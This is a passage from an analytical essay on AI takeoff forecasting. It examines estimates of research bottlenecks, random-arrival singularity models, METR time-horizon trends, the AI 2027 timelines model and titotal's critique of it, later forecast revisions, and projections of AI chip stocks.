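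Changing σ from 1.01 to 0.99 can therefore make a possible explosion nearly impossible. But at 0.99, the ceiling in Davidson's formula is so high that the change would have no practical effect for a very long time. The condition on σ, like Ord's singularities, describes the far end of the curve.

### Two answers from 27 observations

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. The data included staff, wages, computing power and its price.

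Computing power became far cheaper relative to wages over those years, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. If that estimate is right, more AI researchers could make up for a lack of chips.

But perhaps researchers need experiments close in size to the largest AI models, rather than just more computing power. Whitfill and Wu ran the analysis again, dividing each company's computing power for research by the amount it used for training. Training runs had grown so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even as chips got cheaper. Yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on computing power instead of staff. This version gives a σ of −0.10, which the model doesn't allow but which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers achieves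 nothing without more experiments.

Both versions fit the data well, with an R² of 0.86 for the first and 0.98 for the second. Companies don't publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Training compute therefore appears on both sides of the second regression, which makes its higher R² less impressive than it looks. The assumption also keeps the number of large experiments the same every year, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the result "badly wrong".

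The first version has better data, but accounting for the size of training runs changed σ enormously, which should not have happened if that version were correct.

Whitfill and Wu describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but two of the checks on the first version look less reassuring. With only the data since 2020, σ is 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, which is compatible with values above or below 1. Another check adjusts the price of computing power because better software gets more research out of each chip, and it gives a σ of 0.89 with a standard error of 0.10. Under their theory, that value nearly rules out an explosion, although under Davidson's formula, research could still go more than 300 times faster.

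### Are large experiments really the bottleneck?

Davidson had already argued that the second version is too pessimistic. When software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on the same chips. If both inputs always double together, research effort doubles too, and σ drops out of the calculation. The condition is again r > 1.

The sceptics answer that companies will use the more efficient software to train more ambitious models, so experiments near the frontier won't need any less compute. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to learn what they need from smaller experiments. He adds that algorithmic progress did not slow over the past decade, even though the world's capacity for near-frontier experiments fell because the largest training runs grew much faster than the supply of AI chips.

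This is a strong argument against a σ near zero. If large experiments were the only limit on research, and their number was flat or falling, steady progress would mean that ideas had not become harder to find. Nearly every study of research productivity has found the opposite. The argument is weaker against a σ of 0.8, since the companies were also hiring rapidly, and the extra staff could have made up for the lack of growth in large experiments.

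Davidson thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. He bases this partly on asking AI researchers what they could do with unlimited labour, and he finds any ceiling below tenfold implausible. That is reasonable, but the ceiling is then an input, so running the formula provides no further evidence for it. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could raise effective compute for training 100,000-fold in under a year despite the bottleneck.

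More realistic equations are often harder to fit. The economist Phil Trammell has suggested one in which suddenly adding many researchers can't improve software all at once. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill think this equation avoids the unrealistic instant improvement but makes estimation harder.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) avoid choosing a form by asking whether, with staff and computing power held fixed, a 1% improvement in software raises the speed of further improvement by more than 1%. The answer can change over time as people, chips or data run short.

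Cunningham and colleagues estimate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on Epoch's index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports from engineers suggest a figure of about 9% since the launch of coding agents, and it has been rising. Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Ord's analysis implies that a figure above 15% would show that progress was accelerating now, but not how long the acceleration could last.

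### What if improvements arrive at random?

In the standard equation, progress is smooth. Li and colleagues keep its average behaviour but let improvements arrive one at a time, at random moments. Each improvement multiplies software quality by the same factor, and the average wait for the next one gets shorter as the software improves. They use Chan and colleagues' growth exponent of 1.39 and a starting pace that would double software quality every 4.5 months if it never changed.

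In this model the threshold is still r = 1, so a singularity is certain if r is above 1 and impossible otherwise. But the model gives a range of dates instead of a single date, and the width of that range depends on the size of the improvements. Times in the table are in months.

| Size of each improvement | Average date of singularity | 90% range | Improvements needed to detect acceleration | Average wait for them | Average time left |
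|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| Doubling | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

When each improvement is very small, the result matches the smooth equation's 16.65 months. The entire difference between this and the 19 months calculated from Chan and colleagues' numbers comes from two readings of "doubling time". The 19-month calculation adds up whole doublings, the first of which takes the full 4.5 months. In the smooth version, acceleration begins during the first doubling, which therefore takes only 3.9 months.

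Nobody knows which row to use, because a new training method might count as one improvement or as fifty, and Li and colleagues say the size of an improvement doesn't correspond directly to anything in the data. They also prove that equal-sized improvements give the narrowest spread for a given average date and starting pace. Real improvements vary in size, so the ranges in the table are probably too narrow even if everything else is right.

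The forecast's relative uncertainty also doesn't shrink as the singularity approaches. With doubling-sized improvements, the time left averages 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, with a 90% range of 2.1 to 7.1 times, both at the start and when doublings take a week. A government that needs twelve months to prepare and wants a 95% chance of finishing in time would have to begin while software was still expected to take at least 5.6 months to double, which is longer than the 4.5 months the calculation starts from.

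The right-hand side of the table shows how early an observer could tell acceleration from steady exponential growth, with a 5% chance of error either way. If progress comes in many small improvements, the observer gets a fairly early warning. If each improvement is a doubling, the observer needs 17 months to gather enough evidence, which leaves less than two months of warning.

These figures assume an observer who sees every improvement as it happens and knows the original pace and exactly how strong the acceleration would be. Real observers would know much less about all three, but they could look at other evidence, such as the share of research that AI does, instead of waiting for improvements to accumulate.

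Li and colleagues then treat r as uncertain. For illustration, they use a distribution with a 90% range of 0.73 to 2.09, which matches an estimate that Chan and colleagues cite. The chance of a singularity is then 74%. If one occurs, the smooth equation gives a median wait of about 17 months, with a 15% chance of more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten.

The *average* wait is infinite, even excluding the cases where the singularity never comes, because values of r just above 1 produce such long waits. A Monte Carlo simulation would still produce a finite average, but unlike a median, it would depend largely on a few of the slowest runs and would tend to rise as the forecaster added more runs.

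### Which conclusions survive a change of equation?

A large increase in research labour speeds up progress under all of these equations. With chips fixed and σ anywhere from 0.71 to 1, ten times the labour makes research roughly 2.5 to 3 times faster. Progress can become extremely fast without a singularity, although a low σ would keep it within a few times today's pace. The early data provide little evidence about which equation is right.

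The threshold r > 1 is less general. It still separates acceleration from slowdown when improvements arrive at random or after a fixed delay. It fails when research depends on chips and their supply is fixed, unless σ is above 1 or better software reduces the compute each experiment needs as fast as it multiplies researchers.

Growth reaches infinity at a specific date only in a much smaller family of equations, those in which feedback is instant or the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. The claim that all faster-than-exponential growth ends in a singularity holds only for equations that use powers of A. Research speed has a hard ceiling only if σ is below 1. How much warning people would get depends on the size of improvements, which nobody has measured.

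Chan and colleagues calculate that it will take 17 months for progress to become ten times as fast as today. This result doesn't depend on a singularity, so Ord's theorem doesn't refute it, but their calculation assumes that feedback is instant and that experiments don't run short of chips. In Davidson's formula, progress never becomes ten times as fast if σ is 0.71.

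## Where were dated forecasts of automated coding more exact than their evidence?

The equations for an intelligence explosion start on the day AI takes over the research, so they can't be used to predict when that day will come. To predict it, forecasters need a measure of AI's abilities that they can project forward. Since 2025, the most popular one has been METR's time horizon.

METR gives AI models a set of software tasks and estimates how long skilled people take to do them. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model attempts each task about eight times. METR then fits an S-shaped curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The 50% and 80% horizons in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* are the task lengths at which the curve gives the model a 50% or 80% chance of success. The 80% horizon is shorter because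 it requires more reliability.

tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Those two points determine the curve of success rate against task length, which gives GPT-5 about a 36% chance on a task that takes a person four and a half hours and about 13% on one that takes 23 hours. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an AI can do everything a person does in two hours, since GPT-5 failed a fifth of the time on 25-minute tasks.

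METR's first report, in March 2025, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) switched to a new set of tasks and re-estimated horizons for 14 of its 33 models. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raises the implied growth in horizons from tenfold a year to seventeenfold.

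METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The trend is more reliable than any single point on it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human task times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those times, as large as the usual difference between people, would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Long tasks are the hardest to time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the estimated time horizon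 of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current pace, going from the bottom of that range to the top would take 13 months.

Even if the trend were measured perfectly, it would be unclear how much progress a doubling of the time horizon represents. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily for longer tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

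The tasks also have to resemble the work that forecasters care about. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November update included tasks that need judgement. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful.

### The model behind *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario published in April 2025, an AI company develops a superhuman coder in March 2027. A superhuman coder can do any coding task that the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. This milestone is slightly stronger than the Automated Coder in the AI Futures Project's later forecasts. Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic built a timelines model to accompany the scenario.

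The simpler version of the model extends METR's trend. It starts from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and calculates when the horizon will reach the length a superhuman coder needs, which Jurkovic put at a month and a half of human work and Lifland at ten years. The first doubling takes 4.5 months in the median case. In 45% of the simulated runs, each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings slow down in 10% of runs and keep their length in the remaining 45%. The model then shortens the calculated time because better AI speeds up AI research.

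The forecasters preferred a second version, called "benchmarks and gaps". It starts from the predicted date when AI will match the best people on RE-Bench, a METR test of machine-learning engineering. It then extends the time horizon much as the first version does, and adds estimates of how long AI will take to overcome several other obstacles, such as working on large and complicated programs. With Lifland's inputs, the first version gave a median of August 2027 and the second gave December 2028.

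### Infinity in 45 months

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model, based on its code as well as its description. Much of the critique concerned the 10%.

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05, the third about 3.6, and so on. The time for n doublings is:

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

As n increases, 0.9ⁿ approaches zero, so infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. This is Solomonoff's calculation again, except that each step is 10% shorter than the last instead of half as long. The formula doesn't include the starting horizon. The table shows how many months the model gives, assuming a 2,000-hour working year and leaving out any speedup of research by AI.

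| Starting horizon | Length of each doubling | Until 1.5 months of work | Until 10 years of work | Until infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | constant | 45 | 73 | never |
| 15 minutes | 10% shorter each time | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 15 nanoseconds | constant | 206 | 234 | never |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10% shorter each time | 44.6 | 44.8 | 45 |

In the last row, an AI that can do only tasks that take a human 15 billionths of a second becomes a superhuman coder in under four years. When one reader ran the published code from that starting point, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026.

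The table also shows why Lifland and Jurkovic could set very different requirements and still get similar dates. Lifland's ten years is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's month and a half. That difference adds more than two years to the wait if doublings have a constant length, but only eight months if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last. Much of the agreement between their dates therefore comes from the shape of the curve, so the two forecasts support each other less than they seem to.

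In the original model, every accelerating run made each doubling 10% shorter than the last. The forecasters varied the first doubling time, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months, which put the point where the trend reaches infinity 25 to 90 months away. Changing the 10% to 15% or 5% would have moved that point to 30 or 90 months, so the published range of dates left out a source of uncertainty about as large as the one it included. Lifland added a range for the 10% in an update soon afterwards.

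### Curves that fit equally well

Even a range for the 10% would have assumed that each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the last. To test that assumption, titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points. Both had three adjustable numbers, and they fit almost equally well. In one curve, each doubling took about 8% less time than the last, and the horizon became infinite by 2030. In the other, the growth rate rose steadily but the horizon stayed finite, reaching a few months in 2030.

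titotal could get dates for superhuman coding ranging from less than a year away to never by using other curves and plausible excuses for ignoring some of the data. The forecasters agreed with this part of the critique. In the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published that December, they wrote that the section would have been "very at home on our own blog".

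The second version of the model fitted an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores to estimate when AI would match the best people, which the forecasters took to be a score of 1.5. They set the curve's ceiling at 2.0 by judgement and reported that the choice hardly mattered, because ceilings between 1.75 and 2.25 gave similar dates. But all of those are above 1.5, and with a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach the target. When titotal fitted the ceiling to the data instead, the best fit had AI already close to its maximum, far below human level.

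Lifland had a good reason to override the computer. METR's own reference solutions score 1.0, so the ceiling can't be about 0.5. The fitted curve therefore shows that there wasn't enough data to locate the ceiling, and it isn't evidence that AI had reached it. But the sensitivity test was too narrow to cover the most important choice, which was whether to set the ceiling above the target.

The simulation used date ranges that the forecasters chose themselves, not the fitted dates. The fit put the 80% range for reaching the target between early 2026 and early 2027. Lifland entered a range from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic entered a different one. Lifland's wider range probably reflected the uncertainty better than the fit did. But a reader who saw a curve through real test scores could easily have concluded that the scores determined the forecast. The forecasters later made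 the description clearer.

### What the forecasters conceded

By running the model backwards, titotal found its most consequential error. The model should have shown AI giving researchers almost no help in 2022. Instead, it showed AI slowing research to about 0.6 times its speed without AI.

According to Lifland, the model had a bug in how it interpolated AI's effect on the speed of research. The model assumed that AI made progress 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast once a superhuman coder arrived. For the halfway point, the code used the geometric mean of those two numbers, 3.06. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of only the extra speed, which rises from 0.1 to 7.5, and that would have made the halfway figure 1.87. The bug made AI speed up research far too early, and fixing it moved the median forecast nine months later.

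The forecasters paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. After the forecasters addressed all the problems the two had found, and a few they had found themselves, the median in the simpler version moved from August 2027 to November 2029. Its probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The original forecast was given to the nearest month, yet these corrections moved it by 27 months without any new evidence about AI.

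The forecasters also conceded several smaller points. They had argued that the trend was probably steeper than it looked, because companies were releasing models sooner after training them. titotal showed that shorter delays have the opposite effect, making progress look faster in the public record than it was, and the forecasters dropped the argument. They also agreed that they should have studied individual runs more closely, that the two parts of the second version didn't fit together well, and that "exponential" was a confusing name for runs that accelerated once AI started helping with research.

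Another concession concerned a widely shared graph that drew a steep curve through METR's data. The curve had not been produced with the model, though readers took it for the model's prediction. Its caption gave 15% as the amount by which each doubling got easier, which wasn't the model's figure, and a bug made the curve even steeper in 2025. Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, had cited new AI models that landed near the curve as evidence in their favour.

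The graph could also mislead sceptics. When GPT-5 came out with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a reader in tdo's thread pointed out that the curve reached four hours by the end of 2025, and called this strong evidence against the model. The model's central run was lower than that curve in 2025, so the forecasters replied that the correct curve would have made the new data look better for them. That is probably true, but it also means people on both sides spent months comparing data with a curve that wasn't the forecast.

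### What they defended

The forecasters defended their view of the trend's shape, writing that they should have given accelerating doublings *more* than a 45% chance. The first of their two arguments is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would by definition have an infinite time horizon, so if such an AI ever exists, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. METR had made the same argument.

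The second argument is that long projects depend on a few general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, which people use repeatedly. Going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks takes many separate pieces of knowledge, while going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes more of those general skills. Later doublings of task length should therefore be easier.

The first argument is sound if we define the horizon by human time and think superhuman AI is possible. But it doesn't give a date or a rate for the acceleration. The horizon could grow at a steady rate until just before AI overtook people. The forecasters acknowledged this, though they thought gradual acceleration more likely. The second argument does bear on the rate, so Lifland tried to estimate that rate. Without looking at what his answers implied, he judged how hard it would be to extend the horizon at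 different lengths. His answers for hours and weeks implied that each doubling was about 7% easier than the last, while his answers for weeks and years implied 30%.

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 7% less time than the one before, the time horizon becomes infinite after 64 months. With 30%, it does so after 15 months. Lifland didn't regard this as strong evidence, and he kept about 8% for his next model because 30% fitted past data badly. His answers still show how little anyone knew about this number, which the original model had fixed at 10%.

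The forecasters also answered the 15-nanosecond problem by arguing that if doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, an AI with a much shorter horizon should have a much longer doubling time. By that rule, the first doubling from 15 nanoseconds would take 16 years, and reaching 15 minutes would take about 160 years. This removes the absurdity but doesn't help a forecaster who is unsure which acceleration is correct, because the date when the horizon becomes infinite still depends on the doubling time at 15 minutes and the 10% reduction with each doubling.

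The largest disagreement was over whether anybody should use such a model. titotal thought people shouldn't base life decisions on a model with neither strong theory nor a good record of matching data. titotal advised making plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty, and declined to offer a rival forecast. Lifland and Kokotajlo asked which model would be better. They argued that people can't avoid acting on some view of the future. Someone deciding whether to go to law school has to assume something about how soon AI will change the profession, even if they refuse to put a number on it. And "extreme uncertainty" could mean spreading the probability evenly over a thousand years or taking the short forecasts of AI companies seriously, which would lead to very different plans.

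Following titotal's advice does require a rough idea of what is likely, but the best available model may still be too poor to justify a date. A forecaster can say "perhaps within three years, perhaps not for twenty" without a simulation, and in 2025 that would have conveyed most of what the evidence supported. The forecasters themselves compared their work to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which armies run to be better prepared even though they can't predict the war. Preparation is a good reason to write a scenario, but it gives much less support to a median of August 2027.

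### Was 2027 ever the forecast?

The forecasters still called 2027 a serious possibility after the corrections. The corrected model put the chance at about 30% by the end of that year, and many researchers at AI companies expected something similar. The forecasters thought it was important for people not to be confident that powerful AI was far away.

When the AI 2027 scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median for a superhuman coder was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030, both later than the scenario's 2027. Its first footnote, which a commenter quotes in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, said that their medians were "somewhat longer" and that the story showed something like their mode, the single most likely year. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the mode comes well before the median.

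The writers originally chose 2027 because it was Kokotajlo's median at the time, not because the model produced it. His view later moved to 2028, partly because of the modelling, but by then it was too late to rewrite the story. In an AXRP interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that they tried to give the most likely outcome on the main points and then had to fill in many details that they knew were individually unlikely. A story needs specific months, but readers can easily mistake them for the precision of the forecast. In November 2025 the project added a note to its website saying that nobody knew exactly when such AI would arrive.

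### The dates move later, then earlier

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 replaced both earlier versions. It still used METR's trend to estimate when coding would be automated, but it converted the required horizon into an amount of effective compute. The estimated date becomes later if companies run short of chips or money, because effective compute then grows more slowly, and earlier if AI helps with research.

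The model's next stage after automated coding concerns "research taste", the skill of choosing good research directions and learning from experiments. The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes all of a company's human researchers obsolete. After that, the speed of AI progress depends on whether AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. This is much like the comparison between λ and β in Jones's equation.

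The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. The AI Futures Project attributed most of the change to better modelling of how much AI would speed up research before fully automating it. The changes to the equations moved the forecast further than eight months of new data did.

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their forecasts earlier again, by more than a year. METR's new task set gave a faster trend, and recent models had kept up with it, so they cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a constant four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the forecast forward by about six months.

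| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, a later milestone | 2027 | 2027 |

In August 2026 the forecasters added two other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive, partly because nobody knew what horizon it would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. One used AI companies' revenue. The other, which they preferred, used how much AI speeds up software engineers.

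The simplest form of their favourite method has three inputs. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made engineers twice as fast, that the extra speed (the speed multiple minus 1) doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

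| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Months until an Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Engineers are now 1.04 times as fast, the bottom of the range in a METR study | 44 |
| Engineers are now 4 times as fast, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff | 13 |
| Extra speed doubles every 3.5 months | 15 |
| An Automated Coder makes engineers 32 times as fast | 25 |

This is a better model than the one from 2025 because the answer depends on something companies could measure now, and the guess about the distant milestone matters much less. But the measurements are poor. METR thought its own figure was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part, and Anthropic's engineers may well overrate the help they get. The dates produced by using the two figures are more than two and a half years apart.

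Kokotajlo's three methods, based on the time horizon, the speed-up and revenue, gave nearly the same date, which struck him and made him somewhat more confident. He had chosen the inputs without calculating the results, but he chose them all with the same general sense of how soon AI would arrive, and each method fed into the same larger model. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that its forecasters might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. Agreement among one person's three methods is weaker evidence than agreement among three forecasters would be, and the forecasters in this case still disagreed by years.

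### The November revision

That confidence lasted less than three months. After METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues wrote on 10 November that they all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance of AI that could automate all white-collar work before 2028.

The forecasters based their date partly on simple extrapolations, which pointed to automated coding between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also kept the August version of their large model and discarded every simulated run that didn't match METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up progress. The remaining runs had a median of February 2027. When the forecasters also required a match with an estimate for May 2026, the date moved later again.

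Filtering is a reasonable way to learn from a surprise, but it relies on the few unusual runs that matched the speed-up, under 4% even of Kokotajlo's. If the model missed the speed-up because its equations were wrong, those runs may be right for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but couldn't reach a strong conclusion.

The new evidence was also ambiguous, and METR wrote that much of what it had seen at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations. The direction of the revision seems well supported, since most of the simple methods gave 2027 without assuming any further acceleration. The median of February 2027 is less trustworthy because it came from a few filtered runs.

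### Does a good pace vindicate the model?

The forecasters have also graded *AI 2027* against events. In April 2026 they estimated that the world was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August they had raised this to between 70% and 90%, depending on which predictions they counted and how they averaged them. At the revised pace, the superhuman coder that the scenario places in March 2027 would arrive between about June 2027 and January 2028. This is impressive for a scenario written in early 2025, when many experts thought such a system was decades away.

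The average covers very different results. In the August grading, public concern about AI was furthest behind the forecast, though the forecasters suspected they had chosen a poor measure of it. The story also predicted that China would consolidate its AI projects, which the forecasters judged had not yet happened. Revenue grew faster than most things on the list. AI's contribution to research was well behind the forecast, partly because the forecasters had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start.

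Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's findings that by November, AI's contribution to progress was five months ahead of the scenario. Less than two weeks later, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI was far behind. Naam calculated that the 80% time horizon on real work inside the two companies was less than a hundredth of what the scenario's curve implied. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a hundredfold gap equals about two years of growth.

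These results can both be right. The scenario's curve was a forecast of METR's test, and ordinary work is messier than a test, which is one reason Lifland had set the requirement as high as ten years. AI could also speed up research greatly while still needing frequent help on long tasks. But the world is five months ahead of the scenario by one result and about two years behind it by the other, so a single figure for progress relative to the scenario can't be very exact.

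Even if the forecast proved exactly right, the credit would belong mostly to the forecasters' judgement, because they chose the scenario's date before they built the model. The best-known curve didn't come from the model either. Some defenders have suggested treating the model as a check that the scenario didn't contradict known trends. It could be useful for that despite its faults, but it wouldn't then be independent evidence for the date.

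We also can't infer much about the equation from the pace so far. The table shows the 80% time horizon under three assumptions. All three start from 15 minutes in April 2025 and leave out any extra speed from AI research.

| Months after April 2025 | Doubling every 4.5 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | First doubling 4.5 months, each 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 2.5 hours | 1.9 hours |
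| 20 (December 2026) | 5.4 hours | 11.8 hours | 12.0 hours |
| 30 | 25 hours | 81 hours | 344 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 256 hours | 9,900 hours |
| 44 | 219 hours | 1,190 hours | 19 billion hours |

Steady growth at METR's latest rate and the curve that titotal criticized give almost exactly the same time horizon for December 2026. A forecaster who used either would have the same record today. By the end of 2028, steady growth would bring the horizon to about seven months of human work, while the curve would bring it to millions of years.

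The old model's errors may also have offset each other. The bug made AI speed up research too early in the model, which brought the forecast date forward. If METR is right about Anthropic, the later models, with the bug fixed, underestimated AI's help in 2026. The old model could then end up closer to events than its corrected successors, much as Dupuy's two errors about the length of the Gulf War cancelled out, but that wouldn't be evidence that the bug described AI correctly.

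The last two columns will differ about tenfold by January 2028, a gap that still fits within the 95% range METR gave for Opus 4.6. To tell them apart soon after that, METR would need tasks that take people months or years, and a way of knowing how long those tasks take them.

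## How far can the growth of computing power and the adoption of AI be projected?

The numbers of chips and customers are easier to measure than the length of the tasks an AI can do. Takeoff models use the number of chips to calculate effective compute. Customers' payments help to fund more chips, and one of the AI Futures Project's methods for forecasting when the Automated Coder will arrive extrapolates AI companies' revenue. Chips, users and revenue have all grown very fast for several years, and the simplest way to forecast any of them is to assume the trend will continue.

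### How long does a chip last?

The world's stock of AI chips grows with sales and shrinks as owners retire old chips:

dK/dt = S − K/L

K is the number of working chips, S is the number sold per year, and L is the average life of a chip in years. The equation assumes that owners retire chips at a constant rate, which is a third of the stock per year if L is 3.

Suppose sales double every nine months, a continuous growth rate of 0.92 a year. Once the stock K grows at the same rate as annual sales S, dK/dt = 0.92K, so K = S/(0.92 + 1/L), where L is the life of a chip in years. If sales have reached 10 million chips a year, the stock is 8.0 million when chips last three years and 9.2 million when they last six. Doubling the life of a chip raises the stock by only 15%, because in either case most chips are too new to have been retired.

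Now suppose sales stop growing and stay at 10 million a year.

| Years after sales level off | Stock if chips last 3 years | Stock if chips last 6 years | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 million | 9.2 million | 15% |
| 1 | 14.2 million | 17.0 million | 20% |
| 3 | 21.9 million | 29.2 million | 33% |
| 5 | 25.8 million | 37.9 million | 47% |
| 10 | 29.2 million | 50.4 million | 73% |
| Eventually | 30 million | 60 million | 100% |

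Chip lifespan eventually determines how much computing power the world has, but a forecaster who varied it only during the boom would conclude that it hardly mattered. It would look even less important at first if every chip worked for a fixed period and then stopped. The difference in computing power between lifespans of exactly three and exactly six years would then be 6% during the boom, and it would still reach 100% later.

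The boom also makes the life of a chip hard to measure. When sales double every nine months, about 84% of the chips ever sold are less than two years old, and nobody has seen how they age. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* assumes that OpenAI's chips stay in use for several years, because the company reportedly rents most of them on long contracts. This assumption is reasonable for such new chips, but we still don't know what owners will do when the contracts end.

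L may not even be constant. An owner can scrap a working chip because a newer one does more with the same electricity, or keep an old one running because customers will pay for anything available. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, which gives owners a reason to keep old chips. If the boom ended and the shortage eased, owners might retire chips sooner, so L could change just when it started to matter.

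### How fast is computing power growing?

Chip companies often don't disclose how many AI chips they sell. According to The Decoder, Epoch AI estimates sales from financial reports and analysts' estimates, and the results are better for some companies than for others. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 550,503 H100 and H200 chips in the first quarter of 2024, with a 90% range of about 467,000 to 647,000. For one of Google's chips later that year, the top of the range is more than twice the bottom. Epoch warns readers not to take its ranges for Huawei "too literally".

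In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Juniewicz and You (2026) estimate that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the evidence isn't statistically significant. The apparent slowdown could be a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia has begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, but according to Epoch AI it had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter.

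Steady growth and a gradual slowdown both fit the data. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, they will be 98 times as large in five years. If the yearly multiple starts at 2.5 and falls by 0.3 each year, sales will be 22 times as large.

A forecaster can also go wrong by extending the growth of the stock instead of the growth of sales. In Epoch AI's earlier trend line, the world's total AI computing power, or stock, grew 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch estimates that the stock tripled in 2025 and that the capacity added that year was 2.7 times the amount added in 2024. Ignoring retirements, if the stock was 100 units at the start of 2025, companies added 200 units in 2025 and about 74 in 2024, so the stock must have grown almost fourfold in 2024. If they add 2.5 times as much in 2026 as in 2025, the stock will grow about 2.7-fold.

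The stock kept growing faster than sales after the 2023 surge because it started so small. Its growth rate has been falling towards that of sales, and a projection that extends the 3.3-fold trend leaves out this decline. Epoch's estimate of 2.6-fold growth for the latest year is close to the calculated figure.

Other measures of computing power grow at different rates. Li, a researcher at Epoch AI, argues in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) that a chip's arithmetic speed is a poor guide to how well it runs AI, since memory and communication between chips also matter. Taking these into account, Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026) that the capacity to run AI agents had grown nearly twice as much as raw computing power. Epoch AI also found that the computing power of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since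 August 2024.

| What the forecaster extends | Growth per year | Growth over five years at that rate |
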